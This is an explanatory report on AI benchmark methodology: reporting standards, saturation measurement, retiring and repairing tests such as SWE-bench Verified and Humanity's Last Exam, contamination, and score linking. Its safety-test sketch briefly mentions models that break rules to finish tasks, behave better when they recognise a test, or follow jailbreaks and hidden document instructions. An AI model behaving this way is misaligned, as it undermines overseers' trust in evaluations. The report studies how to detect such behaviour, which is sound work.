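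| Model performance | Average or best scores, uncertainty and number of runs |
| Comparison | How well people did on the same test, and who they were |
| Interpretation | Overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, disagreements, and the time available to study results before release |

The developer should also publish at least one sample question and answer, with any dangerous details blacked out. If it has to leave out other information, it can show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report so that readers don't have to rely only on the developer's word.

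An invented sample report in the standard shows why the meaning of a score should be settled in advance. In the example, science students without specialist training get 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert ability, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work. But a score above 60% is only weak evidence of that ability, so the model needs further testing. A single pass mark would not show that a low score is much stronger evidence than a high one.

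STREAM's main limitation is that it covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could satisfy every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as it described the test fully. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. The first version also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, though they think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. A steward could adopt STREAM for reporting but would still have to audit the tests.

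### What benchmarks can't replace

Models taking a benchmark all get much the same questions, which makes their scores comparable but limits what the scores can show. Three other methods cover some of what benchmarks miss.

**Expert red-teaming** can find failures that a fixed list of prompts misses, because a skilled attacker learns from each failed attempt. PRISM Eval's preliminary study for MLCommons showed that this can make a very large difference. Human experts can also look for kinds of failure that no test covers. But two teams with different skills will find different problems, so red-teaming is a poor way to rank models.

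**Uplift studies** measure how much more a model helps people perform a task than existing tools such as internet search do. Researchers often assign people at random to work with or without the model. Unlike a benchmark, these studies can test whether a beginner would ask useful questions, understand the answers and notice the mistakes.

Uplift studies need many participants. Suppose 12% of people complete a task with internet search alone and 20% complete it with a model's help, with 50 people in each group. The uplift is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/50 + 0.20 × 0.80/50), or 7.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −6 to 22 points. Halving the standard error would take four times as many people. A steward could therefore hardly demand a new study for every model, but it could use benchmark scores to decide which models need one.

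The official method for these studies is also unfinished. NIST is accepting comments on its draft guidance until 22 February 2027.

Developers can monitor a model after release for misuse and unexpected behaviour. This can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, and it gives the steward ideas for new tests. But monitoring finds problems only after people may have been hurt, and a developer can't monitor an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer.

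### A sketch of the safety tests

A core set of ten tests might include five on safety. The steward would publish five separate results and no overall safety score.

| Kind | Test | What developers report | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Finding a software flaw and building a working attack | Best performance with safeguards off, in a closed test environment | A developer that doesn't try hard can get a falsely reassuring score |
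| | Secret questions on biology and chemistry, run with a government institute | A STREAM-style summary with human comparison scores | Answering questions isn't the same as doing laboratory work, and few outsiders can check the test |
| Harmful tendencies | Long tasks that are easier to finish by breaking a rule | Share of runs with a violation, and signs that the model suspected a test | The model may behave better because it recognises the test |
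| Safeguards | Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests | Success on each half and on both together | People disagree about what is harmful, and their views change |
| | Jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents | Share of attacks that work, and the number of attempts allowed | Real attackers invent new methods |

The tendencies test is probably the weakest of the five. Researchers can check whether an attack program works, but they can't yet reliably tell whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. The steward could label this result experimental until it has compared scores with the same models' behaviour in real use. It should still include the test from the start, because it is a clear warning sign if a model breaks rules even when it suspects someone is watching.

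## When should a benchmark be revised or retired?

After choosing its capability and safety tests, a steward has to decide how long to keep each one. Acting too soon interrupts a useful series of results, but if the steward waits too long, developers pay to produce scores that no longer mean much. The steward can also repair a test instead of dropping it, so it needs to know what has gone wrong and when.

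### How common is saturation?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks. They took candidates from highly cited papers and from 61 reports that large developers had published on their models since 2022. Candidates from the reports had to appear in at least five of them. A team of 23 researchers then recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and top five scores.

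By their measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%) were highly saturated. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend wasn't statistically significant, although a later analysis of many features together found that age was one of the two most consistent predictors. The figure for the newest group may matter more to a steward, because it means a recent test isn't necessarily useful.

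The study also checked several features that people expect to keep a test useful for longer:

| Feature | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test data | 4 private, 56 public | No clear difference |
| Free-form answers | 31 open-ended, 28 closed | No clear difference |
| Tasks that don't follow a template | 46 without templates, 14 with | No significant difference |
| Several languages | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
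| Selection by experts | Expert-curated and others | Less saturated at similar ages |
| More tasks | All 60 | Less saturated |

The result for expert curation is encouraging, but it is tentative because the groups of benchmarks differed in age. Some leaderboards also leave out new models, so an old test can look unsaturated because nobody has run the best models on it. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI as an expert-curated test that has lasted, but its third version is now saturated.

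The finding that secrecy doesn't help rests on only four private benchmarks. Suppose secrecy halved the risk of saturation, from a half to a quarter. A sample of four would still include two or more saturated benchmarks about 26% of the time, and secrecy would then look useless. A steward would need a comparison with many more private benchmarks before relying on the finding. Even if the finding held up, secrecy would still be worthwhile as a defence against contamination.

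### A formula for saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate reliably and are also near the highest score that models can reach. Their index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's, s₅. It takes three steps:

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, so R measures the gap relative to chance variation. If the models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. The study treats an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

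Here m is the "effective" number of tasks, which is n^α for a test with n tasks. With α = 1, m equals n and SE is the ordinary standard error. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, which makes m the square root of n. Their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the huge ones to seem unsaturated just because of their size.

This choice can decide the result. For example, suppose the best model scores 92% on a test with 1,000 tasks and the fifth-best scores 90%. With α = 0.5, m is about 31.6, so SE = √(0.0736/31.6 + 0.09/31.6) = 0.072. R is then 0.02/0.072 = 0.28, and the index is exp(−0.077) = 0.93.

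| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of tasks | 32 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of the gap | 7.2 points | 1.3 points |
| R | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| Saturation index | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Category | Very high | Low |

A steward that used the index as a trigger would retire this test under one setting and keep it under the other. Across the study, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category when Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, and 48.3% did when they used the top three models instead of the top five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92 in both cases. The index is therefore a reasonable way to decide which tests to inspect first, but a steward would have to justify the settings before using it as a trigger.

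For a single test, α = 1 is easier to defend, because the steward isn't comparing it with tests of very different sizes. But the study's categories don't suit α = 1. An R of 1.56 is below the 1.96 normally needed to be 95% confident of a difference, so the two models in the example are statistically tied even though their saturation is classed as low. An R of 1.96 corresponds to an index of about 0.02. It would be simpler to skip the index and test whether the gap is larger than chance would explain.

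The formula also does not account for how high the scores are, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. If the top five models scored between 30% and 31% on the same test, the index with α = 0.5 would be 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish from saturation. A test of dangerous abilities that every model fails would get the maximum index of 1, even though it is working as intended.

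Part of the finding about larger tests also comes from the formula. More tasks mean a smaller standard error and a lower index, so a larger test looks less saturated even when the models' scores are equally close.

### Other reasons to drop a test

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists saturation as one of seven reasons to deprecate a benchmark. The remedy may be partial, such as deleting some tasks, or the whole benchmark may need to be retired.

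| Reason | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval | None specified |
| Contamination | Models have memorised leaked answers | Remove the leaked tasks |
| Statistical bias | Nearly all cases in a test of spotting anomalies are normal, so a model can score well without spotting any | Rebalance the cases |
| Many wrong labels | A review found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions it analysed | Correct a few errors; drop the section or test if there are many |
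| Obsolete task | Unscrambling words, in a suite meant to test reasoning | Usually retire it |
| Outdated assumptions | Finding one fact in a long text, when real work requires combining several | Usually retire it |
| Changed meanings | Language or social conventions have changed since the makers fixed the labels | None specified |

San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no numerical limits. They want the criteria to work like case law, with each decision guiding later ones. That may suit the research field as a whole, but a steward will face developers who want to know why it is dropping the test they do best on. The steward should set limits in advance for what it can measure, such as the share of faulty tasks, and use judgement for questions like whether a task still matters.

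The process they propose has three phases:

1. **Assessment.** The responsible body regularly checks each test's scores, new criticism and feedback from users. It then decides between partial and full deprecation.
2. **Reporting.** It publishes its reasons and evidence, a timetable, any alternative test, and advice on how to interpret old results. The report should also say who may still use the test, for example for research.
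3. **Notification.** It announces the decision where the benchmark first appeared, marks the test in catalogues much as journals mark retracted papers, and contacts important users directly.

Anyone who disagrees with a decision to retire a benchmark should have a named contact, a date by which they will get an answer, and the chance to propose a repair instead. Independent experts would review the decision. In one invented case, a government safety institute urgently deprecates a university group's test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals, and tells the group only afterwards. The group appeals and adds new compounds and data, and the institute then directs users to the improved version.

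The paper also includes two sample notices for versions of SWE-bench, which describe real faults but give fictional notice periods of three and six months. San Joaquin and colleagues would allow outside bodies to issue such notices because some benchmarks no longer have maintainers. They even suggest blocking access to models whose developers tested them on deprecated benchmarks, which seems disproportionate when a warning beside the score would usually be enough.

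### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was itself a repaired version of SWE-bench, which asked models to fix problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. Some of the original problem descriptions were vague, and some of the automatic checks rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems, three experts for each, and released 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company wanted better measurements partly for its safety framework, in which software-engineering ability was a key component of one risk level for autonomous models.

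Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the test and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company wanted to know whether the models or the test was responsible for the slow progress.

**Faulty tasks.** OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the checks required details that a correct fix didn't need. A fix could pass one set of checks only if it created a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the checks tested work that the description hadn't asked for. One description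 asked for a single repair, but the checks tested three.

The audit covered only hard problems, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole test. It does mean that about 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) were nearly or completely impossible to solve fairly. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best model scored 80.9%, so it may have had fewer than three points left to gain, rather than the apparent 19. Because the audit began with failures, it also couldn't show how often the checks accepted wrong fixes.

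**Contamination.** GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a setting that the problem description left out and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for memorized content, with up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID.

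These results prove that the models had seen some of the material in training, but they don't show how many points it added to their scores. OpenAI competes with the other companies that report scores on the test, so outside evidence is useful. Wang and colleagues' automated audit also found faulty tasks in the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the test "Flawed", although Epoch still lists it and runs 484 of the problems. Keeping a test with a warning makes sense for someone who wants a long record of progress, but less sense for a company that wants to show its new model is better than a rival's.

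Bad checks make a model look less capable than it is, while contamination makes it look more capable, so a benchmark with both faults can still produce ordinary-looking scores. If a safety rule depends on the benchmark, the steward should tell the people who apply the rule as soon as it finds either fault.

In its announcement, OpenAI gave its evidence and recommended an alternative, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It offered no notice period or appeal, and other companies were free to ignore the announcement. A steward's decision would apply to every developer, which makes a fair process more important.

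### How Humanity's Last Exam became HLE-Diamond

Humanity's Last Exam has been revised several times. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a clean-up in April 2025, after a programme that invited the public to report errors. Its makers removed the errors they confirmed, along with questions whose answers were easy to find online. They searched for such questions by picking out those that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, then checked each by hand. They replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve and settled on a final set of 2,500.

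FutureHouse published its criticism of the chemistry and biology answers three months later. According to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the exam's team partly replicated the finding and said it hoped to revise the questions continuously. It then launched HLE-Rolling, a version it updates regularly. By September 2026 the team had also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from its secret set.

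HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the makers refined the original questions with help from research communities.

The original exam could still distinguish between some of the leading models. On Scale's leaderboard, the best model scores 54.8% and the fifth-best 44.5%, which gives a saturation index of 0.34 with α = 0.5 and nearly zero with α = 1. Errors were probably the more pressing reason for the revision, and a steward that monitored only saturation would have missed them.

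A revision can also change what a score means. Artificial Analysis previously used 2,158 text-only questions from the exam, but 272 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond include images. A model that can't read images receives only the text of those questions and is still graded on all 1,000. Unless it can answer some of the image questions from the text alone, it can score at most 72.8%. A steward making a similar change should report scores on the image questions separately, so that readers don't mistake an inability to read images for a lack of knowledge.

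HLE-Rolling, the continually updated version of Humanity's Last Exam, can be corrected quickly, but a score from March and one from September may come from different questions. A fixed version keeps scores comparable, but its known errors accumulate. The steward of a core set could adopt a numbered copy once or twice a year while the benchmark's makers keep revising the rolling version.

Minor repairs need a less formal process. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a new version of a test of banking agents. The old version's grader had made errors when an agent went off course and then recovered. The overall rankings hardly changed after the update. A steward could make such a repair under a minor version number, as long as it regraded the old answers or told readers which scores came from the old grader.

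### A fixed calendar or triggers?

With a fixed calendar, developers know when to budget for new tests, and nobody can accuse the steward of timing a change to help a particular company. But tests stay useful for different lengths of time. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, while the tests that Artificial Analysis dropped had typically lasted about ten months. Under an annual calendar, a test that became saturated in its third month would stay on the list for another nine months, and a good test might be retired simply because the date had arrived.

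Triggers follow the evidence more closely, but they make the list less predictable. One lucky run could set off a trigger when scores are near the limit. Developers would also have some influence, since a company that leads on a test has a reason to dispute evidence against the test.

The steward could combine the two by checking for published triggers every month and normally changing the list only on four fixed dates a year. These limits are examples that a steward would need to try out:

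| What the steward finds | Response | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| The best models from three developers tie for first in two monthly checks in a row | Add harder tasks or replace the test | First fixed date after three months' notice |
| More than 5% of tasks have major faults | Repair or delete them and recalculate scores | When the corrected scores are ready |
| Secret questions or answers have leaked | Suspend the test | Immediately |
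| The task no longer matters | Retire the test | First fixed date after six months' notice |

Scale Labs ranks each model at one plus the number of models whose 95% confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, this rule puts one model alone in first place and the next five in a tie for second. The method tends to declare too many ties, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is real. A steward with results for each task should compare the models task by task instead.

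Even this schedule is slow. Two monthly checks, three months' notice and a wait of up to three more months for the next fixed date can add up to about eight months, almost as long as the typical removed test lasted at Artificial Analysis. The steward therefore needs to start looking for a replacement before any trigger occurs, probably as soon as it admits a test.

### When to keep a saturated safety test

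Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news. If a test is valid, near-perfect scores mean that models have mastered the task. On a safety test, people will also want to know that later models haven't got worse.

Software developers call this kind of check a regression test. It confirms that a change to a program hasn't broken something that used to work. SWE-bench includes such tests, which pass before a model's fix and must still pass afterwards. Developers don't delete a regression test just because their program keeps passing it.

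OpenAI tests whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope, and GPT-6 Astra never did so in that test. If every leading model did as well, the test couldn't rank them, but it could still detect a later model that exceeded its scope, for example because its developer had trained it to be more persistent.

Saturated tests are good at detecting a decline from one model to its successor. Suppose one model refuses 99% of 1,000 harmful requests and its successor refuses 97%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.0099/1000 + 0.0291/1000), or 0.62 points, so the fall is 3.2 times the standard error and very unlikely to be chance. A fall from 50% to 48% would be only 0.9 times its standard error, because scores vary more by chance in the middle of the scale. To detect declines, the steward should compare each model with its predecessor and ask the developer to explain any clear fall.

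Stricter scoring can also make an easy test informative again. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple prompts in groups of four related ones. The top five models scored 96–98% on single attempts. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, which widened the spread from 2 points to about 12. The exam covers everyday tasks such as counting objects in a picture, but the same scoring would suit a test of refusals, since someone who wants harmful help can ask again in different words.

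If a saturated safety test's prompts have leaked, the steward would need to replace them, because a model may have learned to refuse those prompts and little else. On a test of dangerous abilities, a top score means that the model has the ability. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, running the test on OpenAI's next leading model would add little. The test would still be useful for developers of small and open-weight models, who need to know when their models reach the same level.

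Regression checks don't have to take up places in the core. The steward could keep them on a separate list and require only one run of each, then more runs if the score falls. It could also mix old, easy tasks into a newer test without counting them. Artificial Analysis still runs the 30 CritPt physics problems that it no longer counts in its index, so the results could show whether a new model has lost an ability that earlier models had.

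## How can test questions be renewed without losing comparison over time?

When a steward replaces a worn-out test, the new scores usually can't be compared directly with the old ones. If one model got 88% on last year's questions and another got 61% on this year's, the scores alone don't show which model is better. To compare them, the two versions must share some questions or be taken by some of the same models. But a question is more likely to leak the longer it stays in use.

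### What contamination adds to a score

Suppose a model would answer 60% of fresh questions correctly but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test. It will score about 64% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6). A model that would get 90% on fresh questions gains only one point from memorising the same tenth. Contamination therefore helps weaker models more and can hide part of the gap between models.

Published figures often show how much test material models had seen, not how many points it added to their scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 research that found more than 45% overlap between question-answering benchmarks and other text. In the same research, GPT-4 correctly filled in hidden answers to MMLU questions 57% of the time, though a capable model can sometimes guess a hidden answer without having seen it.

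In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the published and saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge. Models then scored 2 points lower on average, but the median fall was 0.6, so a few models' scores must have fallen much further than the rest. The company also corrected some questions and added others, so the result doesn't show how much of the fall came from contamination.

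### Questions that the steward keeps

The most direct defence is to keep the questions and run the tests centrally. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), launched in July 2026, works this way. Organisations supply datasets that nobody else can access, each with a task, and developers volunteer models. The three initial tests all involve images:

| Test | What the model does | Trials | Example model's result (lower is better) |
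|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Judges whether a measurement shows one dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error of 0.27 |
| Human genome | Judges whether software identified genetic variants correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate of 0.56 |
| Public safety | Judges whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost of 0.07 |

The trial counts come from NIST's *AITE Overview* and the results from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, which in mid-August listed only one example model. That model's genome result was worse than guessing, since a program that always gave the same answer would have an average error rate of 0.50.

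This approach needs a supply of exclusive data and staff to run every model. In its road map, NIST (2026) says it eventually wants hundreds of tests but will accept very few in the first phase. The timing of later phases depends on capacity and on how many organisations take part.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't renew them, and there is no clear evidence that private tests saturate more slowly. NIST plans to add harder tasks as models improve, but scores on those won't be comparable with the old ones unless NIST links the two sets of scores. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST also warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks while the programme has so few datasets and tasks.

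### Questions newer than the model

A model can't have trained on questions written after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench collects new problems from three programming-contest sites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. A tester can then choose problems that appeared after a model's cutoff. If one model's data ends in March and another's in June, a fair comparison would use problems from July onwards.

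LiveBench applies the same idea to a wider range of tasks. Its research team updates it every month and publishes the questions after use.

Contest problems cost the steward little because the organisers already write and check them. In most other fields, someone would have to pay for a regular supply of checked questions. Wohnig and colleagues point out that LiveBench depends on one team's willingness to continue.

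Testers need later problems for each new model, but the older models' scores come from earlier ones. If the later problems happen to be harder, progress will seem to slow down. A model with internet access might also find a published solution, however recent the problem is.

Recent questions are not necessarily difficult. Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench and two other tests in January 2026, and *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes all three as saturated.

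### Questions generated by a program

The company Sierra used a program to generate 2,285 tasks for τ²-Bench Telecom, a test of customer-service agents, and then selected 114 of them. In each task, a simulated customer has a problem with phone service, mobile data or picture messages. Software checks whether the phone works at the end, so no person has to grade the conversation.

Most of the work comes at the start, in writing the generator and the checker. After that, a steward could draw another 114 tasks with almost no extra work. But the new tasks would test much the same skills, and a developer with a similar generator could make thousands of practice tasks. One mistake in the generator could also spoil a large share of the tasks.

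A generator can produce new questions of suitable difficulty. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes software that builds prompts by combining plain requests with different "skills". It keeps only those on which at least one model in a reference group succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time. If a new model is too strong or too weak for the existing prompts, the software generates more near the limit of that model's ability and places them on the same difficulty scale as the existing ones.

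### A question bank replaced in portions

Wohnig and colleagues propose retiring a fixed share of questions in every round of testing. They have built a prototype called PeerBench, in which a typical round would take about a month:

1. Contributors write private questions and publish a hash of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the questions.
2. They run the questions on models that came out before the round began, and record the answers.
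3. A public random draw selects some of the questions. Contributors publish these, and others rerun them to check the reported results.
4. At the end, contributors publish everything. Each model's score is an average in which better-quality question sets count for more.

Contributors also put down a deposit, which they can lose for misconduct. The prototype currently retires all the questions after each round, although the proposal recommends retiring only a portion. Wohnig and colleagues want scores to be comparable between rounds but leave the design of a fair scoring system to future work.

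The main drawback of a rotating bank is that the steward must keep writing new questions. Suppose it has 200 questions and replaces the oldest quarter every three months. It then needs 200 new questions a year, each question stays in use for a year, and two successive versions share 150. Those shared questions make it much easier to compare results between versions, but developers' servers may already have received them several times.

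### How testing itself leaks questions

Testers still have to send private questions to the servers that run a closed model, where the developer could save them. The questions could also end up in a later training set by accident, mixed in with other customers' prompts. PeerBench has this problem too, because developers provide access to their models over the internet, but a leak does little harm if nobody uses the questions again.

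The model that grades a test can leak more than the model being tested, because it receives the answers as well as the questions. For example, whoever hosts the OpenAI model that grades AA-Omniscience receives private questions and their answers. There's no sign that OpenAI has misused them. A steward could avoid the risk by grading with an open-weight model on its own computers.

Sending questions to a closed model is harder to avoid. The steward can ask the developer to agree by contract to store nothing, but would struggle to check that it complies. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that developers could submit models in sealed software packages for the steward to run. NIST treats the models and data it receives for AITE as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. Even so, a company may not want its most valuable model on someone else's computers.

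These arrangements can limit what a steward tests. According to NIST, the UK and US institutes ran only selected cybersecurity tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted.

A steward could also look for leaks by comparing a model's score on questions from earlier rounds with its score on questions the steward has never sent to anyone. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts for AILuminate partly for this purpose. But small leaks are hard to detect. If a model scores 65% on 200 old questions and 60% on 200 equally difficult new ones, the difference has a standard error of 4.8 points and could easily be due to chance. The steward would need about 750 questions of each kind for a 5-point difference to be twice its standard error.

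### Accuracy on these questions and on others like them

Chance in the selection of questions also matters when a steward replaces them. AI 800-3, NIST's statistical guide, distinguishes two meanings of a score. NIST's *New Report* explains that benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. A steward that keeps renewing its questions mostly cares about generalised accuracy.

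In the invented bookkeeping test, with 220 tasks (n) and five runs (k), Model B's results had a variance of 0.16 between tasks (T) and 0.09 between attempts at the same task (R).

| What the steward wants to know | Formula | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 220 tasks | √(R/(nk)) | 0.9 points |
| Accuracy on all tasks like them | √(T/n + R/(nk)) | 2.8 points |
| Change in score after replacing every task | √(2T/n + 2R/(nk)) | 4.0 points |
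| Change in score after replacing a quarter of the tasks | √(0.5T/n + 2R/(nk)) | 2.3 points |

The last two rows assume that the new tasks are as hard as the old ones on average and that the steward reruns the whole test. An unchanged model could therefore easily gain or lose 4 points after the steward replaces every task. Replacing a quarter of the tasks at a time nearly halves this random change.

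NIST analysed results from 22 models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and a multilingual version of MMLU. On GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models had significantly different benchmark accuracy, but their generalised accuracy could have been the same. NIST also tried a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. This method gave narrower margins of error than simple averages but needs more assumptions about the questions.

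Question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard GPQA Diamond questions were for the models. So a steward has to measure the difference in difficulty between a new version and the old one, because asking experts to write equally difficult questions isn't enough to make the versions equal.

### The Rasch model

The Rasch model is the simplest method in item response theory, a family of statistical methods that began in educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale:

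ln(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and the left-hand side is the log-odds. A model with an 88% chance of success has odds of 0.88 to 0.12, or 7.33 to 1, so its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 7.33, which is 1.99. At 50% the odds are even and the log-odds are zero.

Suppose a steward runs one model on both an old test and its replacement. It scores 88% on the old test and 52% on the new one. A later model takes only the new test and scores 61%.

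| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 88% (log-odds 1.99) | 52% (0.08) |
| Later model | **about 91%** (2.36), estimated | 61% (0.45) |

The earlier model's ability did not change, so the difference between its two results comes entirely from the tests. The new test is 1.99 − 0.08 = 1.91 units harder. On the new test, the later model is 0.45 − 0.08 = 0.37 units ahead of the earlier one. On the old test, the later model would therefore be at 1.99 + 0.37 = 2.36, which corresponds to a score of about 91%.

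Comparing the scores by adding percentage points would be wrong, because a fixed difference in difficulty has its largest effect on scores near the middle of the scale. The earlier model scored 36 points lower on the new test than on the old one, and adding 36 points to the later model's 61% would give 97%. Under the Rasch model, a 1.91-unit increase in difficulty would lower a score of 95% by 21 points, to 74%, and a score of 20% by 16 points, to 4%.

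The calculation works because difficulty cancels out when two models take the same test, so the 0.37-unit gap between them should be the same on any test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* gives this "test-free measurement" as one reason for the Rasch model's special status. This example applies the Rasch model to overall scores, but applying it to each question separately is more accurate because real tests contain questions of varying difficulty.

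The questions or models that two tests share are called anchors. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that AI testing has an advantage here, because a model can answer every question in every version of a test, which people can rarely do. A model doesn't get tired, and it doesn't learn from the first test unless someone retrains it.

### What can break the link

**A single anchor model.** If each test in the example has 200 questions, chance alone could plausibly put the later model's estimated score on the old test anywhere from 86% to 95%.

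Contamination can make the error larger. Suppose the anchor model had memorised part of the old test and would have scored 80% on fresh questions of the same kind. The new test would then be 1.31 units harder than the old one, not 1.91, and the later model would score about 85% on those fresh questions. The leak in the old test would therefore have made every later model look better than it was.

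Using several anchors reduces these errors and helps to check the method. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined two pairs of tests. If the Rasch model is right, every AI model's log-odds should differ by the same amount between two tests, so a graph of the log-odds on the new test against those on the old should have a slope of 1. For six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.16. That is consistent with a constant shift, but the interval is too wide to confirm it.

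The other link was between two versions of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new version against the old for seven models was 1.21, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 4 in the old version would therefore differ by a factor of about 5.3 in the new one, so converting between versions by adding a constant on the logarithmic scale would be misleading.

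Costa estimates that it would take about 23 to 31 shared models to reliably detect a slope that was wrong by 10%. This assumes that the extra models would be as varied, and their results as noisy, as those in the two samples, so choosing models across the whole range of ability might reduce the number.

More complicated methods still need enough models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six benchmarks. Some traditional methods couldn't handle very large benchmarks. Methods that could sometimes gave unreliable model rankings and estimates of question difficulty when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread.

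**The old and new tests may measure different abilities.** Suppose a second anchor model scores 80% on the old test and 60% on the new one. Based on its results, the new test is only 0.98 units harder, and the later model would score about 81% on the old test instead of 91%. If the difference between the two anchors isn't due to chance, the tests measure different abilities, and the second anchor is relatively better at what the new test measures. No single difficulty figure is then right for both anchors.

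The steward can look for this problem in models' answers to individual questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that, if the Rasch model holds, AI models that get one question right should also be more likely to get any other right. A question that strong models tend to fail and weak models tend to pass may be faulty or test something else, so it would make a poor anchor.

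**Retired models.** A developer can withdraw a closed model, and then nobody else can run it on a new test. Between January and June 2026, Artificial Analysis had to replace two of its AI graders because the Gemini models behind them had been deprecated. It chose an open-weight model to play the customer in τ²-Bench Telecom, partly so that the same version would stay available.

A developer can also change a model without changing its name. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses expected patterns of answers to detect such changes, since a sudden shift in which questions a model gets right suggests that it is no longer the same model.

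If no model has taken both the first and the latest version, the steward has to connect them through a chain of links, and the errors build up. With one anchor and 200 questions per test, each link has a standard error of about 0.26 units. Four independent links would have a combined standard error of about 0.52, which is larger than the gap between the two models in the example.

### Two indexes that link many tests

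Epoch AI's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, extends the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. If α were fixed at 1, the formula would be the Rasch model, but Epoch estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. For example, the two tests below are equally difficult (D = 145.4), but the puzzle test ARC-AGI separates models of similar capability more sharply than WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

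| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

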